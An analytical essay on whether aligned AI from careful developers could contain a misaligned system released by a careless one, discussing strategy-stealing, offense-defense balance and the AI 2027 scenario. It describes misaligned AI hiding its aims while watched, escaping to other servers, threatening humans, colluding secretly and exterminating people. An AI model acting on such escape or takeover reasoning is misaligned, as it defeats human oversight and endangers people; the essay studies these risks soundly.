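# Can aligned AI from careful developers contain a misaligned system from a careless one?

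## The question and what containment would require

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they do not all take the same precautions. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system could pursue aims its developer never intended, and much of their work goes into preventing that. Even if this work succeeds and several developers learn to build powerful systems that do what they should, other developers may not use the method. It would then still be unclear whether the good systems could protect people from a bad one that somebody else builds.

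Suppose five companies can each train an AI system that runs long software projects, breaks into computers and orders laboratory supplies with little supervision. Four of them test every new system and hold it back if the results look bad. The fifth is short of money, so it skips most of the tests and releases its system. Nobody there has noticed that the training went wrong. The system behaves well while people watch, but it pursues computing power and freedom from interference. Within a week, copies of it are running on servers the company does not own. The other four companies together have more computers, and their systems are about as capable and try to do what people want. The question is whether those companies can use their systems to contain the misaligned one.

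### What the words mean, and how far they stretch

An *aligned* system reliably tries to do what its legitimate overseers intend. A *misaligned* system pursues aims its developer did not intend, even when they conflict with human interests. A *careful* developer holds back or adds safeguards when its system may be unsafe, and a *careless* developer doesn't. *Containment* means keeping a misaligned system from causing catastrophe by preventing, withstanding or stopping its actions.

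A misaligned system is dangerous only if it is also capable of undermining human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates a system's capabilities, such as operating on its own for long stretches, from its propensities, meaning whether it would use those capabilities to undermine human control. The same paper also separates alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people might also control an unaligned one if their safety measures are good enough. Researchers dispute whether any measures are good enough for a highly capable system. Reactive containment depends on such measures working, and it is harder because the four careful companies did not build the fifth company's system and have no off switch for it.

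Containment can also fail without the system gaining control of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control. Even if the fifth company's system gains nothing lasting, containment has failed if it wrecks enough power grids and hospitals while searching for servers.

Real developers vary in how careful they are, rather than dividing into four careful companies and one careless one. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The best grade for "existential safety", the part of the index closest to the present question, was a D+. These are one panel's judgments, but on its scale the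 four careful companies in the invented case are more careful than any of the nine it graded.

Alignment also comes in degrees. OpenAI ranked second in that index. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had rated two of its newly disclosed incidents "critical" and had discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. The systems involved did not reliably do what their overseers intended, though this evidence does not show they were hostile to humanity.

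A developer's level of care can also change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic's reason, given in the February 2026 third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Whether this argument is sound or merely convenient, a careless company affects the outcome well before it releases anything, because its presence gives careful companies a reason to be less careful.

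### Four tasks under one name

Containment covers four jobs, and it is quite possible to be hopeful about one and gloomy about another.

The earliest form of containment is to prevent the release. Somebody persuades, pays, regulates or forces the careless company not to build the system, or not to let it out. This *preventive containment* needs no contest between AI systems, but somebody must identify the dangerous project in time to act, and the number of projects to watch tends to grow. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, that the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that two years later, and that by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. As the number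 of developers grows, their decisions about safeguards vary more. A careless actor may not even have to train a model. Meta's model Llama leaked onto the internet a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request, and a small team that holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

*Hardening* means making software, health systems and infrastructure harder to attack before an attack. In the invented case, the four companies' systems would spend the winter looking for flaws in widely used programs, and the owners of those programs would fix them. Nobody needs to know that the fifth company exists, because fixing a flaw stops both criminals and a misaligned system from using it. However, the owners may be slow to fix the flaws, unable to afford the work, or inattentive to warnings.

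Then somebody has to detect the system. The first signs of the fifth company's system, such as a break-in at a data center, might look like the work of an ordinary criminal gang. Forlini reports that detection took OpenAI months, even though it was looking at its own systems. Outsiders looking for someone else's system would have less information. Detection alone also wouldn't stop the system. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that "detection is not prevention" when discussing two popular research programs, one for inspecting a model's internal workings and one for monitoring the reasoning it writes out.

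The remaining task is to stop the misaligned system by cutting off its servers, money and accounts faster than it can replace them. Detecting and stopping together make up *reactive containment*. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* claims that aligned systems able to defend indefinitely would need at least all the capabilities that make the misaligned system a threat. That seems too strong for hardening, where a defender can fix a flaw without being able to do much harm with it. The claim is more plausible for finding and stopping a system that is already loose. This is uncomfortable, because a defender with those capabilities would be about as dangerous as the misaligned system if the defender's own alignment turned out to be faulty.

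Bernardi and colleagues classify the same options by where they intervene in a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it or an uncontrolled system acts without a user, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Preventing release acts on the first two steps. They group interventions at the later steps under *adaptation*, which takes the AI system as given and changes the rest of society. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails. A company can make its employees' addresses harder to find, train employees not to click, or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less. Measures like the last one, which limit the damage from a successful attack, are easy to forget when one pictures containment as a fight. Spare capacity in the power grid and a quick repair plan do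 not stop an attacker, but they can keep the initial harm from becoming a catastrophe.

### Offense and defense

How hard these jobs are depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from military strategy, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies it to computer security. If a $50 lock forces a burglar to spend $500 on tools and time, the balance favors defense. If a $5 gadget opens every $50 lock, it favors offense. Even when the balance favors defense, a household that never buys a lock gets no benefit, and the paper makes the same point about companies that do not invest in security. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor attackers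 in one domain and defenders in another. They expect attackers to have an edge fairly often, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms become rarer and milder when the balance moves toward defense.

### The arithmetic of repeated releases

The invented case has one release in it. A world with many developers would probably see more, and that changes what counts as a good defense. Suppose *k* dangerous releases happen over some period, where "dangerous" means both misaligned and capable of catastrophe. Suppose the defenders contain each one with probability *c*, and that the outcomes are independent, like tosses of a coin. The chance that all *k* go well is *c* multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one failure is

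1 − *c*^*k*.

| Chance of containing each release | 1 release | 10 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a failure would mean a catastrophe nobody recovers from, a defense has to work every time. A defense that works 90% of the time is more likely than not to have failed at least once by the seventh release, and one that works 99% of the time by the 69th.

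The formula also helps compare the four tasks. Preventing releases lowers *k*, while hardening, detecting and stopping raise *c*. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly *k* times (1 − *c*), so halving the number of dangerous releases reduces the risk about as much as halving the failure rate against each. Nobody has measured *c* for a system able to cause a catastrophe, and the values 0.9 and 0.99 are only illustrative.

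The formula also leaves out some important things, including that defenders learn. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, considered it as a model of the many AI systems that a single developer runs, and rejected it partly for this reason. They imagined a developer that, on catching one clear attempt at catastrophe, switches off all its systems until it has shown again that they are safe. Catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before any is caught. If attempts are independent, the chance of that is at most an attempt's probability of success divided by the sum of its probabilities of success and capture.

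Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and an 18% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. Over 100 attempts, the simple formula gives an 87% chance of catastrophe. With the switch-off policy, the chance never exceeds 10%, however many attempts there are.

Unfortunately the policy depends on being able to switch the system off, and the four careful companies can do that only with their own systems, not the fifth company's. When they catch an attempt by one of the fifth company's systems, they learn something, but other copies keep running. What they learn can still help a lot. If the failure rate starts at 10% and the defenders learn enough from each contained release to halve it for the next one, the chance of at least one failure in ten releases is about 19%, compared with 65% if the rate stays at 10%.

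Attackers learn too. Clymer and colleagues note that a system may learn more about the defenses from a failed attempt that nobody notices. Attacks also get cheaper as computing does, and the falling training costs that Bernardi and colleagues describe also increase *k*. If the first release again has a 10% chance of getting through, and each later one is a fifth more likely to get through than the one before, the chance of at least one failure in ten rises to about 96%. So the simple formula could be badly wrong in either direction, depending on whether attackers or defenders learn faster.

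Independence is the other weak assumption. Suppose the defenses are either sound against all ten releases or useless against all ten, with a 90% chance that they are sound. The average containment rate is still 0.9, but the chance of at least one failure is 10%, not the 65% the formula gives. Correlated outcomes across releases therefore make a first failure less likely but a run of failures more likely. Shared weaknesses among the defenders, however, lower *c* itself. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that AI monitors share a blind spot if they all run on one foundation model, the large general-purpose model underneath many separate products. Ten such monitors may be hardly better than one against an attack that exploits that blind spot. Timing also matters. Clymer and colleagues warn about AI systems that misbehave all at once, which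 leaves nobody time to respond to the first. Several dangerous releases in the same month would similarly take away the chance to learn from the first.

Most of the disagreement about containment is over how high *c* can go against a very capable system, and there are three main positions. The first is that an aligned majority or a hardened world can contain such a system. One version of this hope rests on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which says that humans with aligned AI can copy any strategy for gaining influence that an unaligned AI could use. The second is that one capable misaligned system is enough to defeat containment, because it needs only one dangerous technology, or one combination of weaknesses across several domains, that the defenders cannot cover. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who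 says no such technology exists. The third is that the only solution is to prevent anyone from building the dangerous system, which leads to proposals like *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

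## The case that an aligned majority can hold its own

People who think an aligned majority could contain a misaligned system often point to the majority's greater resources. If people with trustworthy AI hold nearly all the computers, money and factories, and a misaligned system holds very few, the people ought to win. Paul Christiano (2019) developed this intuition into an argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* and spent most of the essay looking for ways it could fail.

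### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99%. If we divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI, there are 100 players of equal size. If every human group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, nothing sets that AI apart from the other players, so on average each player ends up with 1% of the long-run influence, and the humans have 99% between them. The humans only need to match the unaligned AI at gaining influence, not be cleverer than it.

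That "if" is the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano assumes that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, humans with similar resources have a comparable plan that would win them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose owners can decide later what to do with it. Money and computing power are flexible, while a factory that can only make paperclips mostly isn't. Christiano specifies flexible influence because people don't yet know what they want from the distant future. An AI that wants only paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, can work toward them from the first day, but the humans have to keep pace with it while leaving their options open.

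The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no guaranteed win because the first player could have used the same plan. Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, rather than watch the rival and imitate it.

The assumption seems most plausible for plain resource gathering. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Some strategies even favor the larger side. If an unaligned system prefers to deal with partners who share its aims, the aligned majority can do the same and will find more partners.

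The mathematics comes from an earlier post by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, *n* players each choose an action, and a rule divides a fixed total of 1 among them. The rule treats all players alike, and it may depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows how the others choose their actions, it can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

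Her proof uses the same splitting argument. The coalition divides into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and each group independently chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the opposition. All *k* groups, counting the opposition, then have the same expected share, so the opposition's is at most 1/*k*. This gives Christiano's 99% when *k* = 100 and 80% when *k* = 5, which would be the four careful companies' share if all five companies were equally large.

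The guarantee is weaker when the numbers don't divide evenly. A reply to Taylor's post described games in which a majority gets less than its proportional share. In one, five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more popular color pays a dollar into a pot that the others split. Two players who agree to pick different colors always come out ahead of the other three combined. If the payoffs are converted into shares of a fixed total, those three can't get more than half, even though they are 60% of the players. But Taylor constructed other games in which any majority gets nearly everything, because only players who match the most popular action get paid, and the majority can agree on that action in private.

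An expected 99% share of influence could mean a steady 99%, or a 99% chance of having all of it and a 1% chance of having none. Only the steady 99% is reassuring for containment, because even a 1% chance of losing everything adds up over repeated releases.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment under Christiano's essay, raised the question of how the world would get to a 99-to-1 split. He usually worried about scenarios where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and there he expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources. He could see the split arising if progress were gradual and developers had mostly solved alignment, but someone still built an unaligned system by accident or on purpose. That is close to the case of the careless fifth company. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a misaligned system might act while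 it is still weak if its developer is going to replace it within months, since waiting to grow stronger may not be an option.

### Where the copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, eight of which concern containment. The other three (values drifting between generations, institutions that pursue their own ends, and complications involving simulated civilizations) have little to do with it.

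He considers alignment the most important. If people can build very smart AI but can't choose its goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone who is happy with whatever goals it ends up with. The invented case assumes that the four careful companies have solved this problem, but not that everyone uses their systems. In the comments, Christiano worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". The fifth company's paying customers would be doing that, and the misaligned share could grow well past 1% without any break-ins.

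Human bodies are another weak point. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people live on, and it doesn't need clean air as they do. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could also favor humans, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. He thinks people could go into some kind of storage as a last resort and come back later, though he expects this almost certainly won't be necessary.

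An attacker can also manipulate people. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, changing what the user wants works as well as breaking the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but most of them would hate to live that way, and Christiano thinks people would lose more by giving up human contact than by isolating themselves physically. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others, which he treats as a separate failure. A simple ideology might spread faster than a subtle one, and people with subtle values can't copy that advantage.

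Threats are harder to answer. In Christiano's example, agents with values X hold 99% of the world, and agents with values Y hold 1% and threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split. Suppose each side cares only about its expected share. If the X-agents think the Y-agents will respond to a refusal by carrying out the threat with probability *p*, refusing is worth 0.99 × (1 − *p*) to them and giving in is worth 0.5, so they do better by giving in once *p* is above about 49.5%. The Y-agents risk only their 1% for a chance at 50%. Even if every refusal ended in destruction, they would gain from making the threat as long as the X-agents gave in more than 2% of the time. The X-agents can't use the same move, because a counter-threat would put their 99% at risk to take away 1%.

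Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because her players divide a total that nobody can destroy. The researcher Lukas Finnveden made the same point in the comments when he sorted the failure modes. The majority could refuse all such demands, since giving in once invites the next group with 1% to try. A known policy of refusing should deter a rival that values its 1%, but it does much less to deter a system that expects its developers to delete it anyway. Such a system has reason to prefer a small chance of winning to certain defeat, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the bargaining problem is and could imagine it being "a big deal".

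Christiano is less worried about recklessness. An agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can use productive but dangerous methods that careful agents avoid. But he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident, so deliberate destroyers are the larger concern. Wei Dai, the essay's most persistent critic in the comments, replied that deliberate destroyers should then be on the list. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this advantage may deserve separate treatment.

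Coordination can also fail. AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to agree on a compromise and work as a unit, while humans argue about how to govern whatever they produce together. A small coalition of such AIs could become very efficient, and humans might be unable to form 99 coalitions that match it. Taylor's proof shows that the 99 human groups don't have to cooperate with one another, but each has to be as well coordinated internally as the AI is. Thousands of copies of one system might coordinate better than any company that has to deal with lawyers, shareholders and time zones. Christiano thought people had decent remedies, such as holding lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands, splitting the proceeds of joint work fairly, or keeping the right to overrule certain uses of that work by vote.

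The last item on Christiano's list is that people care about things besides long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, it competes with 1% against their 9.9%, and its expected share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. A majority could recover some of this, for instance by taxing savings. Scruples about methods are harder to compensate for. In the invented case, the fifth company's system can rent servers with stolen credit cards or read a hospital's email to see who is looking for it. The four companies' systems won't do that, and their owners would be alarmed if they did. Christiano concedes that such strong preferences probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous".

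He still concludes that the assumption, though not really true, is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then thinks about the ways it could fail. He wants it partly as a target for alignment research. Developers would need only aligned AI that doesn't put its users at a disadvantage, rather than AI that beats every unaligned rival. Many readers were less convinced. In a poll attached to the essay, only four of the 23 people whose answers are shown gave the assumption a better than 50% chance of being good enough to act on, and the median was 28%. The respondents were volunteers on one forum, so the poll shows little beyond the views of people who knew the argument.

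Christiano also argues that a large coalition doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Governments, for example, don't usually respond to counterfeiters by counterfeiting money themselves. This point matters more for containment than the verdict does, and it makes several of the failures above look less serious. Coordinated AIs with 1% of the world's computers are less of a worry if the owners of the data centers can shut them down, and people who refuse to steal can still arrest thieves.

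### An AI that waits for its users

Wei Dai's main objection is about the aligned systems themselves. Researchers often want an AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In one common view, such a system serves what its users want in the near term and leaves the long-range planning to them. But people overlook resources that will matter later, and they can't follow a subtle plan even when it is explained to them. An AI that defers to people who make these mistakes will lose ground to one that plans for itself, and the misaligned AI can also exploit the mistakes.

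Christiano replied that he was imagining requests broader than errands, closer to making money while keeping the user in control of it, or to acquiring flexible influence in general. By "preferences" he meant what the user would want after careful reflection, which can differ from what the user would say on the spot. So if the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful, the AI serves the user better by gathering those.

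Dai answered that last point with a chess example. Suppose he has an AI adviser and is playing against a superhuman program. He may know that the program is getting better positions, but that doesn't help him unless he lets his own AI choose every move to win the game, and then it is no longer deferring to his ideas about how to play. He also suspected that Christiano meant narrow preferences when arguing that the AI is safe and broad ones when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano conceded that he had used some terms inconsistently in earlier writing, but he didn't think this hid a serious problem. The exchange ended without agreement on Dai's main objection.

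Dai seems right that a human who approves every move will lose to a good enough opponent, and Christiano seems right that an aligned AI doesn't have to work that way. A user can decide the goal and let the AI choose the moves. But this is safe only if the AI really is aligned, and the four careful companies can't be certain of that. The less sure they are, the more often they will want a person to check a decision before it takes effect, and each check gives the misaligned system time. So the disadvantage Dai describes depends on how much justified confidence the careful developers have in their own systems. It could be small for a company with strong evidence of alignment, and crippling for one that has good intentions but little evidence.

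### Values that cost something to hold

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the values of Anthropic's AI system, Claude, took up the assumption in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, "Can goodness compete?" He argued that even perfect confidence wouldn't settle the matter. He separated the disadvantage of having to point an AI at good values from the disadvantage that comes with the values themselves. Technical research might eliminate the first, but a system that won't lie would still be at a disadvantage against one that will.

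Carlsmith also separates strategy-stealing failures from a more familiar problem, seen in arms races, where both sides would rather spend less and would gain from a deal if they could find one that holds. He is fairly optimistic about such cases. But some rivals have nothing to gain from a deal. His extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would think this a waste and might sign a treaty against it, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn things.

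A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have an advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so guessed that completely unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith admitted during questions that the locust example was "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose the competitor from all possible value systems, including some that nobody may ever build.

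Carlsmith says he is talking about the very long term, and his examples involving galaxies apply less well to the fifth company's servers than his more ordinary ones. Good agents may have frail humans to protect. They may refuse to cause suffering even when it would help them win, or lose time thinking about whether they are making a mistake. All of these would handicap a defender within the first week. His remedy is to constrain competition, either by keeping dangerous value systems from arising or by keeping them from growing too powerful, which is very different from letting an aligned majority compete and expecting it to win because it is larger. He finds the control this might take frightening, and he warns that a world with too much of it could turn out totalitarian or stagnant.

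### If the attacker can eliminate or hide

The symmetry argument is about how influence divides among players who cannot remove one another, as is true of Taylor's players and Christiano's 100 groups. A misaligned system might be able to remove the others. If its plan were to kill everyone, the 99 human groups could not protect themselves by copying it. The closest equivalent would be to shut the misaligned system down before it acts, which is what Christiano means when he says that a majority can stop a minority.

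A rough calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose the misaligned system has a 5% chance of disabling humanity before anyone stops it. There is a 60% chance that people find it and shut it down first, and a 35% chance that the two sides coexist and keep their shares of 1% and 99%. The numbers are made up. The humans' expected share of the future is then

0.05 × 0 + 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.99 ≈ 0.947.

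The humans lose about 5.35 percentage points, of which 5 come from the chance of elimination and 0.35 from coexistence. The symmetry argument applies only to coexistence. If the humans held 99.9% of resources instead of 99%, and nothing else changed, they would gain about 0.3 points. If the chance of elimination fell from 5% to 4%, and the chance of a shutdown rose to match, they would gain 1 point.

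More resources should also change the odds of elimination. If every hour of research is equally likely to turn up a new kind of attack, the side with 99% of the researchers will find any given attack first 99% of the time. But that side still has to protect everyone from the attacks it finds, while the attacker may need to succeed only once. So how much a large lead in resources lowers the chance of elimination depends on the offense-defense balance, which no argument from symmetry can establish.

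Hiding is a different problem. Taylor pointed out that the majority has to know something about its rivals' strategies to copy them, and that a small coalition probably finds it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her proof handles part of this, because the majority's groups need no shared secrets beyond the ones the minority has, but it doesn't cover a rival that nobody knows about. The fifth company's system can look up where the four companies keep their data centers, while they may not know that it has left its own. Christiano's reply that a majority can simply stop a minority also depends on the majority knowing whom to stop.

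Still, the argument is partly right about slow, open competition. A misaligned system with 1% of the world's resources probably can't take over by running better businesses, because aligned systems of similar ability can run them too. A system that has to hide also can't openly buy chips or hire staff. If secrecy limits its growth to 10% a year while everyone else's resources grow by 30%, its share of the total halves in a little over four years. A system that understood this would have good reason to attack early, and the majority would then have to survive the attack with whatever defenses it had already built.

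## The case for making the world harder to attack

A majority may be able to survive an early attack without defeating the attacker. If software, power grids and public health are strong enough, the attack may fail or do limited harm even while the system behind it is still running. The four careful companies could then protect people from the fifth company's system without finding it first.

A better-known claim is that good AI will simply beat bad AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME magazine in January 2024 that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if an AI behaved badly, by accident or by design, smarter good AIs would take it down, as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He wanted companies to publish their models so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always be behind. The interviewer objected that police and armies have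 a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were freely available. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons despite the police's legal monopoly, and that guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. He has since left Meta but still opposes restricting access to AI models. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) has the transcript of a speech at the United Nations in which LeCun called fears about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated".

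LeCun's claim is true only if the good AIs are smarter than the bad one and somebody notices the bad one in time. Neither condition holds in the hypothetical case, where the fifth company's system is about as capable as the others and spreads to other people's servers within a week.

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that people speed up technologies that are more useful for protecting than for attacking, and prefer those that don't put a small group in charge. He called this *d/acc*, with "acc" for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. A year later, Buterin (2025) wrote that he wanted technology that keeps people safe without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter, for example, removes a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory or a misaligned AI. Buterin imagines an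 epidemic in 2042 that dies out mainly because buildings filter their air and enough people put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus.

He distrusts central protectors partly for political reasons. Where attacking is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a ruler who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He also thinks a capable AI could take over a centralized defense system and use it to attack.

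### A scenario in which only one side gets stronger

In 2025 Buterin applied this idea to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its "race" ending, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust with good advice and skillful lobbying. The leading Chinese system is also misaligned, and the two make a secret deal against the humans. In 2029 both are replaced by Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposed to serve both countries but inherits its predecessors' misaligned aims. Consensus-1 covers much of the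 world with robot factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

The writers say they aren't particularly attached to this scenario. They spelled it out in detail because they thought they would learn less from a vague claim that a smart enough AI would find some way to win.

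In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts AI 2027's fast timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects a slower one. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's economy and defenses roughly where they were. Cancer and aging are curable by 2029, yet in 2030 people are still helpless against an infection. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest can install sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps in people's buildings. He thinks such measures could prevent a clean victory for the attacker, though a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

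A partial defense might also discourage the attack. Suppose Consensus-1 values a completely successful attack at 1, any other attack at 0, and leaving the humans alone at 0.9. It gains from attacking only if its chance of complete success is above 90%. Defenses that cut this chance from 99% to 80% would therefore deter it, even though they would probably fail if it attacked anyway.

Deterrence works best against an AI that has a lot to lose. If the fifth company's system expected to be deleted anyway, deterrence would do little to stop it from attacking, though hardening would still make the attack less likely to succeed. An AI in a strong position could also wait. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 delays its betrayal for unusually long because more power makes it more certain to win. Deterrence would then delay the attack, which helps people only if their defenses improve faster than the AI's means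 of attack.

### What has to be true for the defenses to hold

Buterin says defenses can save more than a small community of hobbyists only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the hostile system must not control all of them. The hostile system must also be unable to hack every region's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

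Buterin thinks governments might keep local control of their security by combining locally developed and open-source technology, or might all rely on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir. If a hundred cities bought the same security system, a single flaw could disable it in all of them. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, provided that everyone can use the best tools for finding flaws. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* (2026) reports that he repeated this view in May 2026.

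To protect people from manipulation, Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. People would still face a superhuman persuader, but they would have a slightly weaker AI to help them analyze its messages. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make important decisions.

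Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pointed out that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A small company might work it out in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AI could be undermining the effort. He challenged Buterin to write his own version, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the loyal analysts and when.

Analysts that catch scams might also find nothing wrong with an adviser whose recommendations keep turning out well. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 persuades people mostly by giving them better advice than anyone else can, and *AI 2027* says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

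Still, Kokotajlo partly agrees with Buterin. He accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking) could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he doubts that such a rival would exist or be close enough behind. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds an aligned superintelligence while China's is misaligned. The Chinese system is weaker, so the Americans can get its cooperation by offering it resources in deep space. Containment succeeds in this scenario, but the aligned side has the stronger AI.

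In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project narrows the gap from its earlier scenario, placing two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. The smaller gap makes Buterin's second-strongest AI more plausible, but that AI might still be misaligned.

In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin himself explained how a close race might turn into a runaway victory. Exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose one AI starts with 1.2 units of power and another with 1. If both double every year, the leader always has 1.2 times as much. But if an AI with twice the power takes half as long to double, the leader has 30 units by the time the weaker one reaches 5. Buterin's worst case was a sudden discovery that let one AI find all the other improvements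 before anyone else. His argument for defense is much stronger if progress is spread out than if it comes in such a leap.

### Protecting targets or hunting attackers

Buterin wants defenders to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves." Finding and stopping every dangerous project would take near-universal surveillance. He thinks this approach can work only if one power dominates the world, because rival countries would see each other's security efforts as threats. But he considers a dominant power dangerous, because people would have no defense left if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

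Kokotajlo also prefers armor when it is feasible, but he thinks it sometimes isn't. Societies hunt murderers, for example, because they can't feasibly give everyone effective body armor. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, and that misalignment in weaker ones may be acceptable. He shares Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI, and wants international regulation of AI development.

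The murder example is less reassuring if a single failure could be a catastrophe. Police usually catch murderers only after someone has died, and society survives this, but a plague that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate. Kokotajlo is right, though, that the cost of armor matters. A programmer can send a software fix to millions of computers almost for free, whereas someone has to pay to install and maintain air filters in every building. So armor should be most attractive where it can be copied cheaply, and elsewhere we have to rely more on hunting down attackers.

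### What aligned systems could contribute

Carlsmith's essay "AI for AI safety" lists five ways to use AI to harden the world against rogue systems. AI could improve computer security, making it harder for a rogue system to escape or steal computing power. It could also monitor for rogue activity, detect and block attempts to manipulate people, and help develop countermeasures to particular threats, such as cheap tests and better vaccines for engineered diseases. Finally, ordinary AI systems could compete for the money and influence that a rogue system would seek. Monitoring is closer to finding rogue systems than to hardening the world against them, so this plan mixes the two approaches.

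Ordinary AI systems can compete away the income that a misaligned system would use to grow, which Carlsmith calls "eating free energy". Suppose a copy of the fifth company's system costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $20 an hour doing programming jobs online. Each hour of work pays for 20 more hours of running copies, so the system can multiply quickly without breaking into anything. If competition has pushed the pay down to $1.10, each hour of work pays for only 1.1 more. The system might then turn to theft, which would make good computer security more important. Carlsmith doubts that safety efforts are best directed at increasing this competition, because businesses will probably put many AI systems to work for profit anyway.

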